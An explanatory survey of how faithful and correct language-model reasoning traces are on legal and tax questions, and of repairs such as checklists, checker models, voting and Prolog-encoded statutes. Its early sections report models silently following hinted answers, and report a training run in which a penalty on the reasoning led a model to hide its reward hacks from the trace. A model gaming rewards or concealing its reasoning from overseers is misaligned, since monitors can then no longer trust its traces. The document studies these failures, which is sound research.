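1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random.
3. Ask again, with an opening sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is that option.
4. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.

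The usual score is then the share of those cases in which the trace admits to the hint:

acknowledgment rate = switched and mentioned the hint / switched

In 2025 Anthropic applied a test of this kind to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, though both wrote reasoning long enough to include it.

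*Lie to Me* puts overall faithfulness much higher, at 69.7%, when Claude Sonnet judges the traces. A second method, which combined pattern matching with a locally run model, gave 82.6%. The two methods differed most on "sycophancy" hints, in which the prompt contains someone's opinion (a gap of 43 points), and on "consistency" hints (33 points). This disagreement makes it hard to say how much newer models have improved.

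In every model family, the traces were also less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for legal work, because clients often say what they hope to hear. If Alice adds "my accountant says I can claim Bob", a model may adopt the accountant's view and write a trace that cites only section 151(b).

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that searching for mentions of the hint can also mislead in the other direction, since a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The objection has some force. If the accountant's remark prompted the model to reread section 151(b), and the rereading changed its answer to "yes", the trace would accurately explain that answer even though it left out the remark. The paper's experiments use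 three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on everyday reasoning and science questions, so its argument carries over to statutes better than its measurements do.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

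During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the trace would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in wording must then have come from less wording about each hack, or from traces that contained no hack.

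Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's thoughts. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so we can infer little about Gemini 4 Argon itself from the percentages. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

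Nobody has repeated the experiment with statutes. A legal version might try to prevent skipped conditions by rewarding traces that mention every condition. However, a model could earn that reward without checking the facts, by writing "Bob was nobody's dependent. Met" in every case.

How easily a model can shape its reasoning on request also matters. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark, than any model current in October 2026. The benchmark did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so users could not have known this at the time.

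### Civil procedure, step by step

None of these experiments used legal questions. The fullest study of individual steps in legal traces is *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025). It measures whether the steps are right and whether they support the conclusion, not whether they are faithful. But when false steps end in a right answer, the answer can't have followed from them, so the study also bears on faithfulness.

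The team used 175 multiple-choice questions from a student guide to US civil procedure, the rules for conducting lawsuits. The prompt included the relevant law, so the models did not need to remember it. Five models answered with a chain of thought. The newest was GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date.

Four students, two undergraduates and two graduates, then read 120 traces by hand, covering 30 questions and every model except GPT-4o. They compared each of the 537 steps with an expert's explanation. A single trace took them between 30 and 60 minutes. They sorted errors in the premises, meaning every step before the conclusion, into three kinds:

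- Misinterpretation: the model misreads or omits part of the law or the facts, applies a rule wrongly or incompletely, or makes a wrong assumption.
- Irrelevant premise: the step does nothing to solve the problem.
- Factual hallucination: the step contradicts the facts or invents some.

Of the 131 error labels, 115 were for misinterpretation. That category includes skipped conditions, misread negations and many unconfirmed premises, so the study doesn't show which of the three was most common.

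The team used two scores besides accuracy. Soundness, *S*, is the share of a trace's premises that are free of error:

*S* = sound premises / all premises

Correctness, *C*, is 1 if every premise is sound and the conclusion is right, and 0 otherwise. A trace with four sound premises, one irrelevant premise and the right answer has a soundness of 0.8 but a correctness of 0. The team used GPT-4o to score all 875 traces.

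| Model | Average soundness | Accuracy | Average correctness | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.623 | 37.1% | 13.1% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.493 | 45.1% | 13.7% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.607 | 41.7% | 21.7% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.738 | 72.5% | 41.7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 73.7% | 44.5% | 40% |

The last column is one minus the ratio of correctness to accuracy. Mishra and colleagues explain the fairly high soundness scores by noting that much of each trace repeats the law and facts from the prompt, which is hard to get wrong. The errors are concentrated in the few steps where the model has to infer something new.

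The scores fit that explanation. GPT-4o wrote an average of 5.56 premises per trace. If errors occurred independently across premises, only about 0.784^5.56, or 26%, of its traces would have had no false premise, but at least 44.5% had none. At least on these questions, errors are concentrated in fewer traces than independence would predict, with several errors in each.

### Right answers from false premises

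In the traces that the students read, wrong steps seldom led to right answers. Their labels for the conclusions were:

| Conclusion | Sound premises | False premises | Incomplete premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 35 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong | Not a category | 59 | 11 |

In three more traces, the model picked the right letter but misquoted the option. The published counts omit two of the 120 traces. Of the 48 right answers, 19% came from false premises and 2% from incomplete ones.

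Of the 68 hand-labeled traces with false premises, nine (13%) ended in the right answer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The false premises seem to have led to wrong answers, as they should if the written steps had some influence. These traces don't support Mishra and colleagues' suggestion that models often reach right answers through patterns they picked up in training rather than through genuine reasoning.

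GPT-4o's grades suggest the opposite. For both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o itself, more than half of the traces it marked imperfect ended in the right answer. Luck can't explain that, so either the stronger models reached the answer some other way, or GPT-4o found faults that weren't there.

Only one trace in 120 reached a right answer from incomplete premises, the category for a harmless skipped condition. Such skips may be more common than this suggests, because the students could label an omission "misinterpretation", which would move the trace to right answers from false premises. The team counts a wrong answer from seemingly sound and complete premises as one from incomplete premises, on the ground that the model must have left a key premise unwritten. There is therefore no column for a trace whose steps were adequate but whose conclusion ignored them.

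### Agents with newer models

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The agents could search statutes and cases, and some ran on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge model checked the whole record of each attempt, including the intermediate steps, for 27 kinds of error.

Two of these concern the order of reasoning. "Step skip" covers a trace that merges steps needing separate analysis, or jumps from the facts to a judgment such as "the defendant bears full liability". "Premature closure" is the early commitment mentioned earlier as a possible cause of skipped conditions. For instance, an agent might choose the criminal charge before it has read all the facts. The label applies only when the trace shows no real consideration of alternatives and no balanced analysis, so an agent that states its conclusion first and then supports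 it fully does not commit this error.

A judge can tell whether a trace contains a balanced analysis, but not whether the agent considered alternatives without writing them down. A finding of premature closure therefore depends partly on assuming that what is missing from the text was also missing from the reasoning.

Of the correct answers to the objective questions, 68% had at least one error of law or fact in the record, and 37% had at least one error of procedure. The rate of legal or factual errors varied little across systems, from 61% to 78%, while the rate of procedural errors ranged from 7% to 85%. Procedural errors include memory lapses and misused search tools as well as skipped steps and premature closure, so their rate does not measure skipping alone.

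These rates are much higher than those the students found in civil procedure, partly because of how the study was designed. Of the objective questions from existing benchmarks, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on all 24 attempts. A record counted as legally flawed if it contained any one of 19 kinds of error. Longer answers also had more room for mistakes. Nearly every open-ended case analysis contained a legal error, compared with about 82% of answers to short knowledge questions.

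GPT-5.4 had some of the lowest procedural rates, 8% and 11% in two of its three set-ups. These low rates may reflect good reasoning, but the judge could not read GPT-5.4's hidden chain of thought. In one of those set-ups, the team also switched off the models' thinking text, leaving only the visible dialogue.

### How well models grade steps

Both studies depend on an automatic grader, and both checked its judgments against human ones. On the 537 hand-labeled steps, GPT-4o caught 115 of 132 errors, or 87%. It also flagged 44 of the 405 sound steps, so 28% of its flags were false alarms.

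An 11% false-alarm rate per step adds up over a trace. If the false alarms were independent, GPT-4o would find fault with 44% of flawless five-step traces. In practice they clustered, and it misjudged eight of 36 clean traces, or 22%. For GPT-4 Turbo's traces it misjudged four of 16. If *f* is the true share of right answers with a flaw, and the grader catches every flawed trace and wrongly faults a quarter of the clean ones, then

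*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*) = 0.425

which gives *f* ≈ 23%, not the 42% in the table. Sixteen traces are too few for a precise correction, but the direction is clear. It also removes a good part of the puzzle about right answers from false premises.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o seems to have flagged an error where there was none. Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and doesn't know what she will do afterward. To be domiciled in Colorado, she must live there and intend to stay indefinitely, which means only that she has no definite plan to leave. The trace described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous" and correctly concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado. GPT-4o marked that description as a misinterpretation, but Mishra and colleagues also write of her "ambiguous plans" when they explain the right answer.

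The choice of grader matters a great deal. When Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o, with the same prompts, it still caught about 78% of the errors in Mistral's traces. But it accepted only 21% of the sound steps, so almost any trace would have failed.

In *LexAgentHallu*, the judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of decisions, while the experts agreed with one another on 95.1%. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues take this as proof that the judge is robust. That is fair for single decisions, but the 68% figure counts every record with at least one error. If the judge had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of 15 independent items, it would find an error in 54% of perfect records. Its disagreements with the experts may have been false alarms or missed errors, so the true rate could be well below 68% or close to it.

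Related errors also tend to appear together. Mistakes about deadlines and mistakes about appeals occurred in the same record 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues infer that the two have a common cause in the agent. But a judge that counts one missed appeal deadline as both kinds of mistake would produce the same result.

Omissions are the hardest errors to grade. GPT-4o could not detect any traces that reached a right conclusion from incomplete premises, because such a trace contains no false sentence and looks complete. The judge in *LexAgentHallu* could check for omissions using a checklist for each question, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted from the verified answer and legal experts corrected. Mishra and colleagues likewise say that spotting a misinterpretation requires the expert's answer. Neither study shows how well a grader would do on a new case, where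 nobody has written the answer yet.

Newer graders may do better. The models that calculated tax from contradictory facts recognized most of the contradictions when a separate prompt asked them to check. However, a missing condition may be harder to catch because, unlike a contradiction, it doesn't appear in the text.

### A trace as a legal argument

A lawyer might reply that faithfulness doesn't matter. An appeal court examines the reasons given in a judgment, not the judge's private thinking, and a reader can check Alice's trace the same way. If the facts meet every condition, Alice may claim the exemption, even if the model chose "yes" because of her accountant and wrote the reasons afterward.

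For rules like section 151(b), this reply is largely right. A checker can compare each line with the facts, and a valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion however it was produced. But the checker still has to supply the list of conditions, and the students spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trace.

The reply is weaker when nobody will check later traces. Suppose a firm reviews 100 traces, finds them all sound and lets the model handle the rest alone. The firm is assuming that whatever produced those answers will keep producing good ones. But if the model was following the clients' stated opinions, and those 100 clients happened to be right, the review gives little assurance about the answer for client 101.

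It also works less well where the law leaves room for argument. The $3,000 from Bob's mother, for example, might be a gift or pay, and a competent model could write a respectable argument for either. If Alice mentions that her accountant calls it a gift, the model may argue that it is a gift, and a careful checker may find nothing wrong with the argument. The checker would learn more by asking again, this time saying that the accountant calls it pay.

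## Repairs: checklists, second checks and executable statutes

A reviewer who must list the conditions and spend half an hour on each trace can handle few clients. Most repairs assign part of that work to the model or another program.

### One row per condition

The simplest repair makes the model fill in a table before it answers. The prompt tells it to copy each condition from the statute, quote the words in the description that bear on it, and mark it met, not met or unknown. If the description says nothing about Bob's mother, the table for section 151(b) should look like this:

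| Condition | Quoted fact | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The spouse "has no gross income" | "Bob had no gross income" | Met |
| The spouse "is not the dependent of another taxpayer" | None | Unknown |
| "a joint return is not made" | "Alice filed a separate return" | Met |
| The return includes the spouse's number, section 151(e) | "with Bob's identification number on it" | Met |

A skipped condition now leaves a missing row, which a program can detect if it has the full list of conditions. An unconfirmed premise leaves an empty cell or a quotation that isn't in the description, and a text search will find either. But the search doesn't check whether a quotation supports the premise, so a model could quote "Bob looked after the children at home" as proof that he had no income.

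A misread negation is the error that a text search is most likely to miss. The model copies the joint-return condition correctly, quotes Alice's separate return correctly and then wrongly writes "not met". A person would notice the mistake.

There is some evidence that checklists help. Once the prompt listed the four steps of the human-rights test, GPT-5.4 almost never left out lawfulness. But prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption separately reduced false negatives while adding a larger number of false positives.

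The closest test of working through a legal problem element by element is *Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Yu, Huang and Shao, 2025), which split six Taiwanese exam questions on family and inheritance law into 68 smaller ones. In the step-by-step version, a legal expert confirmed or corrected each answer before the model went on. Gemini's accuracy on the smaller questions rose from 83% to 94% and Grok 3's from 84% to 90%. ChatGPT and Copilot gained two to four points, which could be chance. The team marked an answer wrong, even if the result was right, when the reasoning confused people's roles, so the scores reflect some of the written steps as well as the results.

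The gains combine the effects of splitting the question and of the expert's corrections, because a model that has just been told the right answers to five steps should do better on the sixth. Even with that help, Gemini's full answer to a question about an invalid divorce and a second marriage left out one of the provisions it needed.

### A second reader

A separate checking pass gives the statute and the facts to a new model call, which looks for faults. The contradiction gate described earlier works this way, and it caught most of the conflicting facts that models had not flagged before calculating an answer. It was much less useful for missing facts because it wrongly labeled most sound cases incomplete.

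Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 24 answers, 16 wrong and 8 right. Of the 76 that pass, four are wrong, an error rate of about 5%. That is a large improvement for one extra call. But if the model got those four wrong because of a misreading that the checker also makes, further checks will pass them too.

Mishra and colleagues gave models their list of error types to look for as feedback and saw only a small gain. A checker is more likely to catch a skipped condition if it has information the first reader lacked, such as an expert's list of conditions.

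### Three votes

Voting means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. If each of three answers to a yes/no question has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in about 10% of cases with three answers and about 6% with five. This calculation fails if the errors have a common cause. Suppose the model misreads the rule every time in 15% of cases and makes random errors in about 6% of the rest, which again gives a 20% error rate. A majority vote of three removes most of the random errors but is still wrong in about 16% of cases.

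Jurayj and colleagues tested a strict form of voting on SARA's 100 tax calculations. They accepted an amount only if two separate runs agreed on it, and otherwise sent the case to a human expert. They scored the final amounts and did not examine the traces.

| Model | One run: right, wrong | Two runs agree: right, wrong | No agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22, 78 | 16, 15 | 69 |
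| GPT-4.1 | 48, 52 | 42, 13 | 45 |
| o3 | 56, 44 | 41, 17 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74, 26 | 66, 12 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 76, 24 | 73, 9 | 18 |

In 17 cases, both runs of o3 gave the same wrong amount. Two unrelated mistakes would almost never produce the same amount, so both runs most likely misread the statute or the facts in the same way. Agreement is weaker evidence on SARA's yes/no questions, where any two wrong answers agree.

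Voting can therefore catch any of the three errors if the model makes it only occasionally. It would not have helped Anna, whose deadline OpenAI's Astra omitted in all five attempts, or the investor whom Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed to be an Indian resident in all 20 runs.

### Training on diagnosed mistakes

Another approach is to change the model itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, trained two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on mistakes like their own:

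1. The small model answers a legal question and writes out its reasoning.
2. A larger model compares this with the correct answer and names the fault, for instance "missing condition". It then writes a general instruction for repeating the fault, such as treating a limited right as absolute.
3. The larger model follows that instruction on another question to produce a flawed answer, and then writes a sound one.
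4. The small model rates both answers.
5. Training on the selected pairs makes the small model more likely to write the sound answer and less likely to write the flawed one.

The fourth step removes pairs that are too easy. If *s* is the small model's confidence that an answer is correct, the difficulty of a pair is

*s*(flawed) − *s*(sound)

and the team kept only pairs above a set threshold. A positive value means that the small model preferred the flawed answer.

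On SARA's yes/no cases, accuracy rose from 59% to about 75% for the smaller model and from 66% to between 73% and 75% for the other. The larger models that wrote the training examples scored 83% and 86%. Li and colleagues also had a separate model, Qwen3-8B, check the reasoning for errors. The share of the smallest model's responses that passed this check rose from 18% to 44% at best. Qwen3-8B still flagged errors in the reasoning behind at least 40% of the trained models' correct answers, though a model that small probably raises many false alarms.

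The team's example shows how training can teach a model the wrong lesson. A privacy policy states that an app may automatically collect the "Wi-Fi mac address in your area", a number that identifies a device. The question is whether the policy describes advertising networks or other third parties as collecting the user's address. The small model answered no, since the clause doesn't mention third parties, but the answer key lists yes as correct.

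The "sound" training answer reaches yes by citing a section title that contains the word "Advertising" and the lack of a prohibition. After training, the small model also answered yes, giving as one reason that automatic collection "often involves third-party services". The training had rewarded this unconfirmed premise. A better diagnosis would not have prevented this, because the method treats the answer key as correct and builds the reasoning to fit it.

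Training has also done little for tax calculations. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on rule problems and their Prolog solutions. With worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on the hard baggage cases rose from 16% to as much as 60%, but no version reached 10% on the hard tax calculations.

### The exemption as a program

In the remaining repairs, the model only translates the statute or the facts into a formal language. A symbolic solver, a program that derives answers from formal rules and facts, then applies the rule.

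The model for this approach is a Prolog version of the British Nationality Act 1981, which Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published in 1986. Simpson and colleagues describe its rules as Horn clauses with "negation as failure". A Horn clause has one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. Negation as failure is Prolog's closed-world "not", written `\+`.

Parts of the Act suit this well. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Here the law itself makes silence favor the child. Section 151(b) has no such words, but Prolog treats it in the same way. This fuller version of the earlier program includes the known facts about Alice and Bob:

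```
:- dynamic dependent/3, joint_return/3.

spouse(alice, bob, 2017).
gross_income(bob, 2017, 0).

other_dependent(S, T, Year) :-
    dependent(S, Payer, Year), Payer \= T.

exemption(T, S, Year) :-
    spouse(T, S, Year),
    gross_income(S, Year, 0),
    \+ other_dependent(S, T, Year),
    \+ joint_return(T, S, Year).
```

The query `exemption(alice, bob, 2017)` runs as follows:

1. The program finds that Bob is Alice's spouse and that his gross income is zero.
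2. It looks for a taxpayer other than Alice who has Bob as a dependent and finds none. The search fails, so `\+` succeeds.
3. It looks for a joint return, finds none, and `\+` succeeds again.
4. It answers `true`.

Adding the line `dependent(bob, bobs_mother, 2017).` changes the answer to `false`. Without it, the program returns `true` both when Bob's mother supports him and when nobody has asked whether she does.

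The program's opening line contributes to this because it declares that facts about dependents and joint returns may be absent. Without that line, SWI-Prolog, the version that several of these studies use, stops with an error because `dependent` has no definition. With it, Prolog returns "no" and gives no sign that a fact is missing. The same happens without the line if the program records any other dependent, such as Alice's child, because `dependent` then has a definition.

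A programmer can preserve "unknown" by writing one rule for granting the exemption and another for refusing it, each requiring positively stated facts. If neither rule succeeds, the answer is unknown. However, someone has to enter every negative, including that Bob is nobody's dependent. For a true exception, this requirement would be a mistake, as in the GDPR program that required proof that no exception applied.

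### Tax answers by program

Jurayj and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the tax in SARA's 100 cases:

- Direct: the model reads the statutes and the facts and works out the amount itself.
- Own program: the model translates both the statutes and the facts into Prolog, and the solver runs the program.
- Encoded statute: the solver already has the correct, hand-written Prolog version of the statutes. The model translates only the facts, with five similar cases and their translations as examples.

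An answer had to be right to the dollar. If a program crashed, returned something other than an amount or ran for more than ten seconds, the case counted as an abstention. The figures give right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Model | Direct | Own program | Encoded statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76, 24, 0 | 53, 13, 34 | 86, 9, 5 |
| o3 | 56, 44, 0 | 75, 15, 10 | 81, 13, 6 |
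| GPT-4.1 | 48, 52, 0 | 39, 31, 30 | 87, 8, 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74, 26, 0 | 38, 10, 52 | 40, 16, 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22, 78, 0 | 11, 43, 46 | 78, 18, 4 |

When the five models had to write the whole program, only o3 got more cases right than it did by answering directly. All five gave fewer wrong answers, but for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, abstentions mostly replaced right answers. A crash at least alerts the user to look elsewhere, but it results from a coding error, and a program that misstates the law, for example by omitting the dependency condition, can still run without crashing.

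The encoded statute helped the two ordinary chat models most. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 22 correct answers to 78, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, fell from 74 to 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training for long reasoning may make a model worse at the simpler task of copying a pattern from examples.

In these last results, GPT-5's nine wrong answers and five abstentions must all come from its translation of the few sentences about each taxpayer, because the hand-written program answers all 100 cases correctly when people translate the descriptions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the encoded statute, because the model also received solved cases chosen for their similarity.

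Requiring two different methods to agree can remove errors that two runs of one method share. When two direct answers from o3 agreed, they were wrong 29% of the time. When a direct answer agreed with the answer from a program o3 wrote, they were wrong 16% of the time. For R1 the error rate fell from 15% to 8%, but for GPT-5 it stayed at about 11%. A model that misreads section 151(b) can make the same mistake in both its program and its reasoning trace.

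### What a wrong answer costs

The same study put a price on errors. It imagines a company that prepares returns and pays for its mistakes:

- If the answer is too high, the company pays the excess.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is larger, the company pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- Smaller shortfalls cost nothing.
- An abstention costs $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing.

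The average over all cases is the break-even price, the least the company could charge without losing money. A company that always abstained would have to charge $270. It would have to charge $299 if it used GPT-5's direct answers, although 76 of them were right, and $6,432 if it used o3's, because some of o3's errors were enormous. The price fell to $47 when o3 used its own programs.

The lowest price was $15.78, for GPT-5 with the encoded statute. Five abstentions account for $13.50 of that and nine wrong answers for the other $2.28. The paper's discussion section attributes the $15.78 to a version that requires two runs to agree, but its results section gives $29.28 for that version. Requiring agreement cut the wrong answers from nine to six without reducing their total cost, so the three it removed must have cost almost nothing and were probably small shortfalls.

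A low price therefore doesn't mean that a system applies the law correctly. A skipped condition that lowers the computed tax by $4,000 costs the company nothing, but the taxpayer still owes the money. The figures are also unstable, because one large overstatement can dominate the result from 100 cases. GPT-4.1 with the encoded statute gave the most correct answers, but its price was $248, give or take $342.

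### One reading of the statute for everyone

Encoding a statute by hand takes a lot of work. The multi-agent framework in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, by Sadowski and Chudziak, has models write the encoding and then reuses it. Some agents extract the statute's concepts and rules, another merges them, and another checks them for consistency. Another agent writes a Python program that calculates the tax. If the system gets a training case wrong, a judge decides whether the vocabulary or the code is at fault and sends the faulty part back.

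For each new case, a model records the facts in the fixed vocabulary, a solver draws conclusions from them (for example, that Alice is a surviving spouse), and the Python program calculates the amount. In the evaluation, OpenAI's o1 prepared the rules once, and other models used them on 96 SARA cases. An answer within 10% counted as correct.

| Model | Direct | Writes its own code | Shared rules from o1 |
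|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.9% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.0% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 22.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.9% | 42.7% | 78.1% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 91.7% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 82.3% | 96.9% | 77.1% |

The paper's main result is a rise from 18.8% to 76.4% for models without extended reasoning. For the two GPT models, nearly all of the gain came from letting them write code. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen gained mainly from the shared rules, which in effect gave them a stronger model's reading of the statute. The two reasoning models did better with their own code than with the shared rules.

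An omission in a shared reading affects everyone it applies to, whereas a condition skipped in a trace affects one client. The vocabulary had no term for itemized deductions. In one case, Alice earned $33,408 in 2010 and had four itemized deductions totaling $9,582. The system recorded her income but dropped the deductions, so it overstated her tax, as it did for other taxpayers who itemized.

The same record lists Alice as unmarried, though the description does not mention her marital status. This did no harm because SARA's answer key makes the same assumption. But nothing in the record shows that the model supplied this unconfirmed premise, so later steps will use it as an established fact.

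### When a solver beats a chain of thought

*PrologMCP* (2026) points out that a solver preserves correctness through many steps by construction, while nothing guarantees that each sentence a language model writes follows from the one before. How much this advantage matters depends on how often models still write steps that don't follow.

Strong models seldom benefit from a solver on short problems. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared chain-of-thought reasoning with solver-augmented reasoning on three standard sets of logic puzzles. Each model had one attempt, with no voting or repair. Adding a solver changed the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-5 by less than one percentage point. Earlier studies with GPT-4 and GPT-4o had reported gains of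 12 to 26 points on one of these sets, but they also used worked examples and either repair or voting.

The team then generated harder problems. The table shows how the two approaches compared as the proofs grew longer.

| Steps in the proof | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

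The solver's lead also grew with the number of negations, from two points on problems with the fewest to seven on those with the most. Even with the solver, accuracy fell as problems got longer. The solver's own reasoning doesn't become less reliable with length, but the model has more sentences to translate, and a single inconsistent name can prevent the solver from linking one inference to the next.

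These problems probably favor the solver. The team generated them from formal logic and discarded those where a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's, and Wang and colleagues treat the measured advantage as an upper bound. The sentences are also much plainer than those in a tax statute and contain few of the scope problems that made NormBench hard, so the comparison mostly measures the work that comes after understanding the rule.

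Two of the team's examples show mistakes at that earlier stage. Claude Sonnet 4 read "The limousine is older than the sedan" and wrote that the limousine was newer. In another problem, it worked out that a character called Bob was green and concluded that he was not white, because people in such puzzles usually have one color. The premises don't say so, and the right answer was "unknown". A solver given either statement would still reason from it correctly.

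Solvers have no consistent advantage on legal problems either. On the hard cases in DeonticBench, Dou and colleagues found that whether generating a program or answering directly worked better depended on the subject and the model. Programs failed to run more often than direct attempts failed to give a usable answer, but many errors came from programs that ran and gave the wrong result, mostly because they contained incorrect rules or misrecorded facts.

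### Is a program a better place for a misreading?

The program runs exactly as written, so any remaining misreading must be in the translation. Supporters argue that the error is easier to find there. A dropped "not" may be one word among hundreds in a trace, while in the program above it is a missing `\+` on a line of its own. Once Alice and Bob are married, the rule has three yes/no conditions, so a reviewer can also run all eight combinations and compare the results with a table worked out by hand.

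Common measures of translation quality don't test for this. *Closing the Loop* (2026) treats the translation of law into code as proven feasible, and cites a study in which GPT-4.1 wrote French tax rules in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. But code can be syntactically valid, meaning that the computer accepts it, even when a rule is missing an exception.

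Debugging that responds only to failures has the same limitation. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o translated section 121, the rule about selling a home, and corrected the clauses that Prolog reported as failing. A clause that runs but misstates the law produces no report. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three translations by a model from January 2024 contained errors of this kind. The code ran and looked plausible, and the errors were found only while the paper was being written.

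Testing against known answers works better. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs with one function for each calculated line. They ran each program on human-written returns, and the model rewrote the function for any line that came out wrong. They then froze the program and tested it on returns from TaxCalcBench that it had never processed. For comparison, they tried ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the whole program. The figures are the share of 2025 returns with every line correct.

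| Model | Direct, with web search | Program, first attempt | After ordinary debugging | After line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Testing and repair made the programs far more accurate than direct answers. Line-by-line repair did not always work better than ordinary debugging, though ordinary debugging made the programs of GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 worse on the 2024 forms. The comparison with direct answers is rough because, judging by the percentages, the first column covers about 50 returns and the others about 40. Forms are also easier to translate into programs than statutes are, since the IRS has already turned the law into numbered instructions.

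The study's most useful evidence on misreadings comes from 50 randomly chosen lines. A coding agent tried to prove that Opus 5.5's version of each line gives the same result as the human-written version for every possible input. It succeeded for 43 lines, and for each of the other seven, it found an input on which the two versions differ. Opus's version was wrong in six of those. In the seventh, the human-written version used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

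By this count, 12% of Opus's lines were wrong for some taxpayer, although more than 97% of the lines on the test returns came out right after repair. Both figures can hold because the returns used for repair exercised over 93% of the lines but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take. A condition that matters only to widowed taxpayers can stay wrong until the program processes a widowed taxpayer's return. In RULEARENA, too, the rules that models missed most often were ones that only some taxpayers need.

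No one can run such a proof on a trace, because a trace covers only one taxpayer. In this respect a misreading is better in a program than in a trace, but it is also more dangerous there. GPT-5.5 mistranslated the line that computes the refund on the 2024 form, which made every return with a refund wrong. Only 35% of returns were fully correct, though 91% of the individual lines were. An error that common is easy to notice, but one that affects only a few widowed taxpayers could go unnoticed for years.

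The advantage depends on reusing one encoding of the statute, so that a single careful review covers every client. When a model translates the statute again for each client, as in DeonticBench and the "own program" tests, each program can contain a new misreading, and a lawyer who can read Prolog has to review it. Even a single careful review is expensive. Han and colleagues say that Direct File, the IRS's own filing system, took $16 million and more than two years of work.

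Even when a statute is encoded perfectly, each client's facts still have to be translated into the program's input, and GPT-5 failed at that in 14 of 100 short cases. The table from the start of this section could help if its quoted facts served as that input and an empty cell stopped the calculation. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* partly does this by attaching an explanation and a confidence score to each recorded fact. None of these studies measured how many false facts would be kept out by requiring a quotation.
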